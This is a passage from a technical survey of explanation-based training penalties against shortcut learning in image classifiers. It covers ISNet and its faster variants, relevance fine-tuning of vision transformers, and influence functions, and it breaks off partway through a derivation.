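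They also give a theoretical argument from deep Taylor decomposition, which justifies LRP as a set of linear approximations, one at each unit. Each approximation starts from a reference point and is more accurate when that point is close to the unit's actual inputs. LRP-0 uses a reference of zero, while the epsilon rule uses the actual inputs multiplied by $\varepsilon/(a_k + \varepsilon)$, where $a_k$ is the unit's output. Bassi and colleagues say this is much closer to the actual inputs, but with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is true only of weakly active units. For an output of 1, the reference is only 1% of the way from zero to the actual inputs. The theory therefore supports damping weak units but gives little reason to expect a better approximation at strong ones.

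The experimental support comes from an ablation that kept the ISNet loss but replaced the LRP heatmaps with gradient times input. With VGG-19, which has 19 layers, the replacement worked almost as well as LRP. With DenseNet121, which has 121 layers, the heatmap loss stayed high and unstable under every learning rate, momentum and loss setting tested. It also failed to converge in preliminary tests of DenseNet121 on the dog photographs that VGG-19 had handled, so the choice of images does not explain the failure.

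The ablation removed both the z-B rule and $\varepsilon$, but an ISNet can train with the epsilon rule in its first layer instead, so removing $\varepsilon$ is the more likely cause. It is less certain that depth was the obstacle, because DenseNet121 also has many skip connections and VGG-19 has none.

LRP penalties do not help with every propagation rule. Bassi and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, penalties based on the alpha-beta rule did not make networks resistant to background shortcuts.

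### The ISNet loss

The full loss is a weighted average of the ordinary classification loss $L_C$ and a heatmap loss:

$$L_{IS} = (1 - P)\,L_C + P\,(w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2), \qquad 0 \le P \le 1$$

$L_1$ penalizes relevance on the background, and $L_2$ keeps relevance on the foreground within a normal range. The ratio $P/(1-P)$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in other explanation penalties. At $P = 0.7$, the heatmap loss has 2.3 times the weight of the classification loss. If $P$ is too low, the network continues to use the background, and if it is too high, classification accuracy improves very slowly during training. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ matter much less than $P$.

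To compute $L_1$, the software first takes the absolute value of every relevance, so that positive and negative evidence count equally. It divides the heatmap by the average absolute relevance of the foreground and then sets the foreground to zero. What remains states how much each background pixel matters compared with a typical foreground pixel. A weighted average turns these values into one number $r$ for each color channel:

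$$r = \frac{\sum_i d^{\,i}\,V_i}{\sum_i d^{\,i}}$$

$V_1$ is the largest value, $V_2$ the next largest and so on. If $d = 1$, every pixel has equal weight, and as $d$ approaches 0, only the largest value counts. Finally, Bassi and colleagues map $r$ to $r/(r+E)$, which lies between 0 and 1, and take the cross-entropy with a target of zero. The two steps simplify to

$$-\ln\Big(1 - \frac{r}{r+E}\Big) = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{r}{E}\Big)$$

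and they set $E$ to 1. $L_1$ is the average of this quantity over images, classes and color channels.

The choice of $d$ matters for small shortcuts. Suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image has a background patch of 100 pixels, each five times as relevant as the average foreground pixel, and no other background relevance. With $d = 1$, the patch hardly affects the average, and the penalty is 0.01. The penalty rises to 0.97 with $d = 0.996$ and to 1.79 with $d = 0.9$. Bassi and colleagues suggest trying these three values, but warn that low values can make training less stable.

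A network can reduce the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues by becoming less sensitive to the whole image. Dividing by the foreground relevance prevents this in $L_1$, which does not change if all relevances shrink by the same factor. For example, if $x_1$ is the foreground and $x_2$ the background in the unit above, the LRP-0 relevances of 2 and $-1$ give a ratio of 0.5, and halving both weights leaves the ratio unchanged.

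Two other loopholes remain. $L_1$ is zero if the heatmap is zero everywhere, because a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. It also falls if the foreground relevance grows without limit while the background relevance stays the same. $L_2$ discourages both. With $g$ as the total absolute relevance of the foreground, it is the average over heatmaps of

$$\begin{cases} (C_1 - g)^2/C_1^2 & \text{if } g < C_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } C_1 \le g \le C_2 \\ (g - C_2)^2/C_1^2 & \text{if } g > C_2 \end{cases}$$

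The limits $C_1$ and $C_2$ come from the heatmaps of an ordinary classifier with the same architecture. Within those limits, $L_2$ is zero and the classification loss mainly determines which parts of the foreground the network uses. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) later replaced the square with a linear function for $g$ above $C_1 + C_2$, because very large relevances early in training could produce enormous gradients.

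Biases absorb some relevance, so training can also lower relevance by adjusting them, without changing what the network uses. ISNet's software therefore prevents the heatmap loss from updating the biases directly, though the classification loss still trains them. CDEP's published formula has no such safeguard.

Training must also differentiate the heatmap with respect to the weights. The original ISNet does this with a second stack of layers, the LRP Block, which mirrors the classifier and shares its weights. For each convolutional or fully connected layer, the block recomputes $z$, adds the epsilon term, divides the incoming relevance by the result, multiplies by the transposed weights, and then multiplies by the layer's input. These are standard operations, so ordinary backpropagation can run through the classifier and the block together. As with an input-gradient penalty, each training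 step has to differentiate through a backward pass.

### Masks during training only

An ISNet needs a mask that separates foreground from background in every training image. People can draw the masks, or a segmentation network can produce them. For chest X-rays, Bassi and colleagues used a U-Net, a common network for medical images, that an earlier study had trained to outline lungs. For dog photographs that came only with bounding boxes, they used DeepMAC, a segmentation network that can outline kinds of objects absent from its training data.

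These masks mark everything outside the subject as background, so nobody has to know in advance what the shortcut looks like. A hospital's text label, a marker on the shoulder and a dark border all count as background. But the penalty does nothing about a shortcut inside the foreground, such as one that overlaps the lungs.

After training, the network needs neither masks nor heatmaps, because both are used only to calculate the loss. Removing the LRP Block leaves an ordinary classifier of the original size. The usual alternative is to run a segmentation network first, erase the background and classify what is left, which requires running two networks on every new image. Leaving out the segmentation step after training does not work. When Bassi and colleagues gave whole X-rays to a classifier trained on segmented ones, its average F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217.

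### Why one heatmap is not enough

People who use LRP to understand a prediction usually explain only the winning class. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) criticizes this practice because it ignores the other classes and can credit the wrong parts of the image. The problem is worse for a penalty because training can move the shortcut to wherever the loss does not apply.

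Let $x_1$ be a foreground pixel and $x_2$ a background pixel, and let two classes have the scores

$$z_A = x_1, \qquad z_B = 1.5x_1 - x_2$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ the scores are 1 and 0.5, so class A wins. Without the background pixel, B would win by 1.5 to 1. The background pixel therefore determines the prediction, but it has no relevance in the heatmap for A because it only lowers B's score.

The original ISNet makes a heatmap for every class and penalizes both positive and negative background relevance in each one. This covers every way the background could change the ranking of the classes, but the computation per image grows with the number of classes. Bassi and colleagues estimated that training on 120 dog breeds would take about two months.

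### The Faster ISNet variants

*Faster ISNet* offers three ways to avoid making a heatmap for every class. The Dual ISNet makes two heatmaps per image, while the Selective and Stochastic ISNets each make one.

An obvious shortcut is to start LRP from all class scores at once, which gives a joint heatmap in a single backward pass. Unfortunately, relevances from different classes can cancel. Suppose the scores are

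$$z_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_B = 2.5x_1 - x_2$$

At $(1, 1)$, class A wins by 2 to 1.5. Without the background pixel, B would win by 2.5 to 1. The background pixel has a relevance of 1 for A and $-1$ for B, so its joint relevance is zero. The table gives the relevance of $x_2$ in each kind of heatmap, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore.

| Heatmap | $z_A = x_1$, $z_B = 1.5x_1 - x_2$ | $z_A = x_1 + x_2$, $z_B = 2.5x_1 - x_2$ |
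|---|---|---|
| Winning class, A | 0 | 1 |
| Losing class, B | −1 | −1 |
| Joint, epsilon rule | −1 | 0 |
| Joint, z-plus rule | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax-based, for the lowest class | −1 | −2 |

**Dual ISNet** penalizes both joint heatmaps. The z-plus heatmap contains no negative relevance, so its positive relevance can't be cancelled out. Bassi and colleagues reason that once training removes the background's positive relevance from this heatmap, only negative background relevance remains in the epsilon heatmap, and the loss can then remove that too.

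This works for both networks in the table, but a background pixel can also help a class by suppressing a unit that counts against it. The z-plus rule drops both negative steps. Take the hidden units $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, with scores

$$z_A = 3.5h_1 - h_2, \qquad z_B = h_1 + h_2$$

At $(1, 1)$, A wins by 2.5 to 2, but without the background pixel $x_2$, B would win by 3 to 1.5. The relevance of $x_2$ is 1 for A and $-1$ for B, so the two cancel in the joint epsilon heatmap. In the joint z-plus heatmap, its relevance is zero because $x_2$ has a negative weight in $h_2$. If the Dual ISNet used these rules in every layer, it would not penalize $x_2$.

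This happens because, for small $\varepsilon$, the joint epsilon heatmap explains the sum of all class scores, whereas the prediction depends on their differences. The counterexample does not show that training produces such solutions. A Dual ISNet's performance did not fall when Bassi and colleagues removed planted background shapes from test images.

**Selective ISNet** starts LRP from a quantity that already compares the classes. If $P_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, this quantity is

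$$\eta_c = \ln\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{c' \ne c} e^{z_{c'}}$$

With two classes, it is the difference between their scores, so it detects the background pixel in both columns of the table. Bassi and colleagues explain the class with the lowest score. Relevances are small when $P_c$ is near 0.5, which is common for the highest-scoring class early in training but rare for the lowest-scoring class.

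With more than two classes, a single heatmap comparing one class with the others can give some effects little weight. Suppose three classes have scores of 5, 3 and 0. The heatmap for the lowest class weights the other two by their relative probabilities, 88% and 12%. A background feature that lowers only the middle class's score therefore appears at about an eighth of its full strength, even if that class would have the highest score without it.

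**Stochastic ISNet** picks one class at random for each image and explains that class's ordinary score. The highest-scoring class has a 50% chance of being picked, and the other classes split the remaining 50% equally. Because each explanation uses only one class's score, scores from different classes cannot cancel, and over many training steps the penalty reaches every class.

If every class were equally likely to be chosen for the heatmap, a background feature that raises the winning score would rarely be penalized. With 120 classes and 100 images of one breed, a network that classifies those images correctly would average fewer than one heatmap of the winning class per pass through them. With the 50% rule, it averages about 50. But each losing class has only a 0.4% chance per image, so a feature that affects only one losing class's score is still rarely penalized.

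Bassi and colleagues also introduced LRP Deep Supervision, an optional addition to all three variants. LRP produces a heatmap at every hidden layer on its way back to the input, and this method applies the heatmap loss to several of them, using masks shrunk to match. Keeping the later layers focused on the foreground is easier than controlling the whole network at once, and Bassi and colleagues expected the method to help when the main heatmap loss converges poorly. On the 120 dog breeds, it improved the Selective and Stochastic ISNets but made little difference to the Dual ISNet.

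### LRP-Flex

The LRP Block needs separate code for each architecture. The original version handled DenseNets, VGG networks and simple sequential networks in about 2,000 lines, and adding ResNets and the z-plus rule brought it to about 4,000. LRP-Flex, which Bassi and colleagues introduced alongside the faster variants, replaces most of this code with a small change to ordinary backpropagation.

The software uses the recursion for $G$ directly. During the forward pass, it stores the output $a$ of every ReLU. It then computes the gradient of a class score with respect to the image, but at each ReLU it multiplies the signal by $a/(a + \varepsilon)$ instead of by 0 or 1. Multiplying the result by the image gives the epsilon-rule heatmap. The software switches this change off when it computes the gradient of the training loss. For a Selective ISNet, it starts from a version of $\eta_c$ with small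 constants added, because $\eta_c$ grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1.

In this basic form, LRP-Flex gives no relevance to pixels with a value of zero. Stopping the modified pass after the first layer and applying the z-B rule there avoids this but requires some additional code.

LRP-Flex can train the original, Selective and Stochastic ISNets on any architecture whose only hidden-layer nonlinearity is ReLU. It does not compute z-plus heatmaps, so the Dual ISNet still needs the LRP Block. The restriction to ReLUs also excludes standard transformers, many of which use GELU, a smooth activation that can output negative values. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adapts LRP to such networks by propagating relevance only through non-negative products of input and weight. Like z-plus, this discards negative evidence, so a penalty on a single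 class's heatmap could miss background features that lower that class's score.

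## Tests of relevance penalties on backgrounds, X-rays and transformers

Bassi and colleagues first tested the ISNet on images in which they had planted a shortcut, so that they could remove or change it. They then trained it on chest X-rays that already contained shortcuts, and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals. They compared it with eight other networks:

- an ordinary classifier
- a classifier with the input-gradient penalty (RRR)
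- an ISNet that penalizes gradient times input instead of LRP relevance
- GAIN, which trains the network's GradCAM heatmaps to match the subject
- a pipeline in which a U-Net erases the background before a second network classifies the image
- a multi-task U-Net, which outlines the subject and classifies the image at the same time
- AG-Sononet and a vision transformer, which learn where to look without any masks

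### Planted shapes

Bassi and colleagues added a triangle, circle or square to the background of every training image, choosing the shape by class. The images were photographs of three dog breeds, chest X-rays (normal, pneumonia or COVID-19) and photographs of faces (smiling, rosy cheeks or high cheekbones). They tested each network on images with the same shapes as in training, with no shapes, and with shapes from a different class. The table gives the F1 score averaged over classes for these three tests, in that order.

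| Network | Dogs | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 / 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.54 / 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.85 / 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.79 / 0.77 / 0.56 |
| GAIN | 0.94 / 0.45 / 0.10 | 0.41 / 0.31 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.63 |
| Pipeline | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.79 |
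| Multi-task U-Net | 0.52 / 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.67 / 0.34 / 0.16 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.35 |
| AG-Sononet | 0.96 / 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.39 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.33 |
| Vision transformer | 0.64 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.68 / 0.65 / 0.53 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.93 / 0.42 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.64 / 0.40 |
| Ordinary, no shapes in training | – / 0.56 / – | – / 0.55 / – | – / 0.80 / – |

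Only the ISNet and the pipeline kept the same score in all three tests on all three datasets. The ordinary classifier recognized 192 of 201 dogs with the shapes present, 89 with the shapes removed and 10 with misleading shapes.

Testing with misleading shapes is stricter than testing with the shapes removed. On the dog images, the network with the input-gradient penalty did as well as the ISNet when the shapes were removed, but its score fell to 0.30 when they were misleading. It had learned something about dogs but still relied on the shape when one was present. None of the skin-lesion comparisons included a test with misleading cues.

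A constant score can also mean that a network has learned very little. The gradient-times-input version scored 0.50 on faces regardless of the shapes, compared with 0.81 for the ISNet. It matched the ISNet only on the dogs, where both used VGG-19 instead of DenseNet121. The gradient-times-input version's heatmap loss had failed to converge with DenseNet121.

On dogs and faces, the ISNet did about as well as an ordinary classifier trained without the shapes, so the penalty did not reduce its accuracy. The dog scores are low, though, given that guessing among three breeds would score about 0.33. The dog dataset had only 501 images, and the ISNet's lead over the pipeline on it is within the margin of error. On the X-rays, the ISNet scored 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a classifier trained without shapes. Bassi and colleagues attribute this difference to shortcuts already present in the X-rays.

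### X-rays from other hospitals

Large public collections of COVID-19 X-rays contain few or no patients without the disease, so researchers take the healthy and pneumonia cases from other collections, which come from other hospitals. A network can then learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. In an earlier study that Bassi and colleagues cite, a network could identify which collection an X-ray came from even after the lungs were removed from the picture.

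Bassi and colleagues trained on such a mixture and tested on 3,180 X-rays from hospitals and cities not represented in the training set. They did the same for tuberculosis, where all the positive training cases came from one large collection and all the healthy ones from another. They did not add shapes to the images in these experiments.

| Network | COVID-19, F1 | COVID-19, AUC | Tuberculosis, F1 | Tuberculosis, AUC |
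|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.738 | 0.809 |
| Pipeline | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.566 | 0.576 |
| GAIN | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.599 | 0.676 |
| Vision transformer | 0.460 | 0.683 | 0.526 | 0.558 |
| Multi-task U-Net | 0.374 | 0.553 | 0.524 | 0.549 |
| AG-Sononet | 0.356 | 0.591 | 0.613 | 0.717 |

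The ordinary classifier labeled 608 of the 1,295 pneumonia cases as COVID-19, while the ISNet mislabeled only four this way. Of the 1,273 cases the ISNet labeled as COVID-19, 1,266 had the disease. But it recognized only 84% of the COVID-19 cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary classifier. CDEP produced a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed cancers on the skin lesions, which might have been only a change of threshold. A change of threshold can't explain the ISNet's result, because the AUC for COVID-19 also rose, from 0.86 to 0.98. The ISNet did poorly on healthy patients, labeling 157 of 370 as having pneumonia. It recognized only 57% of the healthy patients, while the pipeline recognized 80%.

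On tuberculosis X-rays from the same sources as the training set, the ISNet scored 0.974, slightly below the ordinary classifier's score of over 0.985. On X-rays from other sources, the ISNet scored higher than the ordinary classifier, as one would expect if the ordinary classifier had been using a shortcut. But the ISNet's score still fell to 0.738, so removing the influence of the background solved only part of the problem. The drop may have come from differences between the patients in the collections, or from traces of the hospital in the lung region of the images, such as a scanner's typical contrast.

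The input-gradient penalty came second on tuberculosis but did no better than ordinary training on COVID-19. Bassi and colleagues attribute this to noise in the input gradients of deep networks. They also think the pipeline did poorly because erasing the background gives the second network new shortcuts, namely the outline of the lungs and the blank area around them, whereas an ISNet always receives the whole image.

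GAIN learned to produce heatmaps that avoided the background while the background still influenced its predictions. This failure matters for any penalty on GradCAM. Similarly, the multi-task U-Net could outline the lungs correctly with one output while using the background for the other.

A radiologist without access to the network marked the signs of disease on some X-rays. These areas correlated with the ones that influenced the ISNet. The external tests are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, but each disease had only one external test set, and the ISNet's developers chose the settings for all the networks they compared.

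### Which faster variants held up

In *Faster ISNet*, Bassi and colleagues tested the three variants that need only one or two heatmaps per image. They planted white pixels in the background of MNIST digits, at positions that indicated the digit. They also wrote a number identifying the breed in the background of photographs of 120 dog breeds. The third test used the same COVID-19 X-rays as before, with no planted shortcut. The last two columns give scores with the shortcut present, removed and misleading.

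| Network | COVID-19, F1 | MNIST, accuracy | 120 dog breeds, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ISNet | 0.773 | 0.985 / 0.985 / 0.985 | – |
| Dual ISNet | 0.715 | 0.979 / 0.979 / 0.979 | 0.905 / 0.905 / 0.905 |
| Selective ISNet | 0.770 | 0.967 / 0.967 / 0.967 | 0.799 / 0.798 / 0.799 |
| Stochastic ISNet | 0.731 | 0.983 / 0.983 / 0.983 | 0.859 / 0.857 / 0.857 |
| Softmax gradient times input | 0.323 | 0.949 / 0.949 / 0.949 | 0.550 / 0.550 / 0.550 |
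| Input-gradient penalty | 0.550 | 0.970 / 0.967 / 0.967 | 0.941 / 0.569 / 0.465 |
| GAIN | 0.466 | – | 0.804 / 0.803 / 0.803 |
| Pipeline | 0.645 | – | 0.896 / 0.897 / 0.897 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.546 | 1.000 / 0.654 / 0.124 | 1.000 / 0.547 / 0.454 |
| Ordinary, nothing planted | – | – / 0.985 / – | – / 0.809 / – |

All three variants ignored the planted shortcuts, but they differed in how well they learned the task. The Dual ISNet did best of the three on the dogs and worst on the X-rays. The Selective ISNet did worst on the dogs and best on the X-rays, where it nearly matched the original ISNet. Adding LRP Deep Supervision raised the Selective ISNet's score on the dogs from 0.799 to 0.900 and the Stochastic ISNet's from 0.857 to 0.885, while the Dual ISNet's fell slightly, from 0.905 to 0.895. Because the best variant depended on the dataset, the results do not allow a general ranking.

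The Dual ISNet and the pipeline also beat the ordinary classifier trained on dog photographs without a planted shortcut, which scored 0.809. The masks apparently helped even when no shortcut was planted, perhaps because the photographs have varied backgrounds and the breeds look very similar.

The input-gradient penalty worked almost as well as the ISNets on MNIST but gave little protection on the dogs. Bassi and colleagues found that the network had reduced this penalty by making all of its input gradients smaller, which the ISNet's loss prevents. The gradient-times-input version also worked on MNIST, but the network trained with it barely learned to tell the dogs apart, with an AUC close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A penalty's success on small images of digits is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a deep network on photographs.

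### Fine-tuning vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and uses attention to combine information from them. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned ImageNet-trained transformers so that relevance would fall on the object. They used only 1,500 images with masks, three for each of 500 classes. The masks came either from human annotators or from TokenCut, an automatic method that needs no labels.

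Their relevance map is not LRP, although it serves the same purpose. In each attention layer, they multiply the attention weights $A$ by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, set negative products to zero and average over the attention heads. They then combine the layers by matrix multiplication:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

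$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the row for the token that the network uses for classification gives the relevance of each patch. The fine-tuning loss is

$$L = 0.8\,(2\,L_{\text{bg}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{fg}}) + 0.2\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

$L_{\text{bg}}$ is the mean squared relevance of the background, and $L_{\text{fg}}$ is the mean squared distance of the object's relevance from 1, the highest possible value. $L_{\text{fg}}$ has a small weight because a network should be able to rely mainly on distinctive parts of an object. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy with the network's own predicted class, so it increases the network's confidence and needs no labels.

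The next table gives the average change in accuracy over seven transformers, in percentage points.

| Test set | Contents | Human masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Same source as training | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | New images chosen in the same way | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that mislead classifiers | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
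| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and sculptures | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains were smallest on sketches and art, which often have a plain background or none. This supports the idea that the networks improved by relying less on backgrounds. Classes with no masks in the fine-tuning set gained about as much on the shifted test sets as classes with masks.

Chefer and colleagues also removed one loss term at a time. The full loss raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer, from 16.0% to 24.1%. Removing the background term lowered this to 19.1%, while removing the foreground term left it at 24.1%, so penalizing the background mattered much more than rewarding the object. Accuracy was 21.5% when ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels replaced the confidence term, and 17.9% when the confidence term was left out.

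The input-gradient penalty reached 18.9% on the same test, but Chefer and colleagues paired it with the true labels. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the 21.5% result, which reduces the relevance penalty's advantage from 5.2 points to 2.6. They also had trouble finding settings that suited both parts of the input-gradient loss.

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) use LRP itself for this kind of fine-tuning in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*. They compute the relevance map with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, and replace the object mask with a mask of parts and surroundings that help identify the object. A language model proposes these concepts, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in the image. The loss averages $-\log \Phi_p$ over the marked area and $-\log(1 - \Phi_p)$ over everything else, where $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of patch $p$,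 scaled between 0 and 1. It also includes the confidence term of Chefer and colleagues.

They compared the two kinds of mask under the same loss:

| Network and mask | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| ViT-B, object masks | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B, concept masks | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |
| DINOv2, before fine-tuning | 83.2% | 17.5% | 36.8% |
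| DINOv2, object masks | 82.0% | 25.9% | 43.2% |
| DINOv2, concept masks | 83.6% | 27.9% | 43.9% |

Object masks account for most of the gain on the shifted test sets. Concept masks raise accuracy there by up to two more points and avoid the small loss on ordinary ImageNet images. But the paper's figures for ViT-B with concept masks on ImageNet-A range from 24.1% to 27.8% in different experiments, so a two-point difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

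Elisha and colleagues also tried other relevance methods in the same loss. On ImageNet-A, GradCAM gave 25.9% and AttnLRP 27.8%. The choice of explanation method evidently mattered much less here than for the ISNet in deep convolutional networks. Their test of the separate loss terms adds little, because its ImageNet-A figures for ViT-B are all within 0.2 points of those Chefer and colleagues had already published for a different map and different masks.

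Both methods produce maps with no negative relevance, so if the maps explain only one class, the penalty could miss a background feature that lowers the scores of other classes.

### What a background mask cannot address

A background penalty only works if the shortcut is in the background. In ColorMNIST, for example, the color is on the digit, where relevance is allowed, so the penalty could be zero whether the network used the digit's color or its shape. The same is true of surgical ink drawn across a skin lesion or a hospital's marker that overlaps a lung. A more detailed mask could exclude the ink or the marker, but only if someone knew about it, and the mask would also exclude whatever was underneath.

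Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes object size among the misleading features it considers. Size can become a shortcut when large objects mostly belong to one class, but no set of pixels contains only the size. A scanner's contrast or noise is similar, because it affects the lungs as well as the background.

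Other methods can represent such features differently. Right Reason ClArC, which Delzer and Bender tested, finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to the unwanted feature and penalizes sensitivity to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds images to the training set that have been altered just enough to change the network's prediction. In their experiments, with little data and very strong shortcuts, counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalization most consistently. They did not test CDEP, the ISNet or the input-gradient penalty, so their results do not show how these methods compare with penalties on image regions. Most of the methods they tested also need labels showing which training examples contain the unwanted feature. These labels are often impractical to collect by hand, and an automatic tool for finding them worked poorly when exceptions to the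 shortcut were rare.

A background can also contain legitimate evidence. Elisha and colleagues give the example of water, which can help a network recognize a duck, and their concept masks can include it. Chefer and colleagues found that the effect of their fine-tuning varied considerably between classes, and suggest that some objects are harder to recognize without their surroundings. Whether a network should use the water depends on where people will use the network, which a mask does not show.

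### Relevance as a guide instead of a penalty

Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, used LRP in training without penalizing anything. In few-shot classification, a network must tell apart new classes after seeing only a few examples of each, here one or five. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. LRP then propagates relevance from that prediction back to the features that enter the final classifier, and the software scales the relevance $R$ to lie between −1 and 1. It multiplies each feature by

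$$w = 1 + R$$

which can double a feature or remove it, and the classifier predicts again. The loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropies of the two predictions.

Sun and colleagues argue that this discourages overspecialized features. If the network wrongly favors a class, the features that led to the mistake become larger, so the second prediction is worse and training corrects those features more strongly. They trained three kinds of network on miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, and tested them on other image collections. The table gives accuracy with five examples per class for the cross-attention network, which benefited most.

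| Test collection | Ordinary training | LRP-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 79.6% | 80.9% |
| Birds | 63.1% | 66.6% |
| Cars | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| Places | 72.9% | 74.9% |
| Plants | 50.5% | 53.3% |

These gains are larger than the margins of error of about 0.4 points. For an older model called RelationNet, most gains were under one point, and with one example per class its accuracy on places fell slightly. The method doesn't need masks, but without them it cannot target a known shortcut. If a colored patch helps the network predict "benign", the features that detect the patch get a weight above 1, like useful features of the lesion.

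Researchers working with language models have also used relevance mainly as a guide. Four papers from 2026 show the range:

- *DECSELFMASK* (2026) uses AttnLRP to choose which words to hide while training a text classifier.
- *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) assigns relevance to a model's parameters and makes smaller updates to the important ones, so that the model retains earlier tasks.
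- *Support or Magnitude?* (2026) selects training examples by the relevance of a model's neurons.
- *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies relevance while a finished model is answering.

None of these methods penalizes relevance on words or image regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. LRP penalties that do so are still rare for transformers, and there seems to be no established example for language models. One obstacle may be the number of heatmaps, since a language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, while a classifier makes only one per input. *DECSELFMASK* computes relevance for a single output token because the computation needed to cover all of them grows with the length of the output.

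## Constraining influence functions

Input gradients, contextual decomposition and relevance propagation all explain a network whose parameters are fixed. An influence function instead estimates how the trained parameters, or a prediction, would change if one training example had a different weight or different contents. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021) used influence functions for the explanation penalty RBR. They argued that an explanation should account for the learning process, because a network picks up a shortcut feature from its training examples.

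### From one training example to a prediction

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Their derivation starts from trained parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ training examples:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

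Each example $z_i$ consists of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. At the minimum, the gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero.

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimizes $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. The parameters move by some amount $\Delta$ to a new minimum, where

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

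For small $\Delta$, the first term is approximately $H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ with respect to the parameters. In the second term, the effect of $\Delta$ is a product of two small quantities, so the approximation ignores it. This leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0$, which gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

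Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The inverse Hessian accounts for how the other examples limit the change in the parameters. In directions where the average loss curves steeply, moving the parameters quickly worsens the fit to the rest of the data, so the parameters move only a little. In flat directions, they can move much further.

The numbers 1, 2 and 6 make a simple example. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is their mean, 3, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change $\theta$ by $\frac{1}{3}(3 - 6) = -1$, to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is $-1.5$, and the estimated change has the right sign but is too small. With $n$ numbers, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so the error becomes negligible in a large dataset.

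The chain rule turns the change in the parameters into a change in a prediction. Per unit of extra weight on $z$, the loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ changes by

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

### A score for each feature

To study a change in the contents of an example, Koh and Liang moved a weight of $\epsilon$ from $(x, y)$ to an altered copy $(x + \delta, y)$. The effect on the parameters depends on the difference between the two loss gradients. For small $\delta$, this difference is approximately $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)\,\delta$. The matrix $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$ is a mixed derivative, with one row per parameter and one column per input feature. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss gradient for one parameter changes as one feature changes. The influence on the test loss is then

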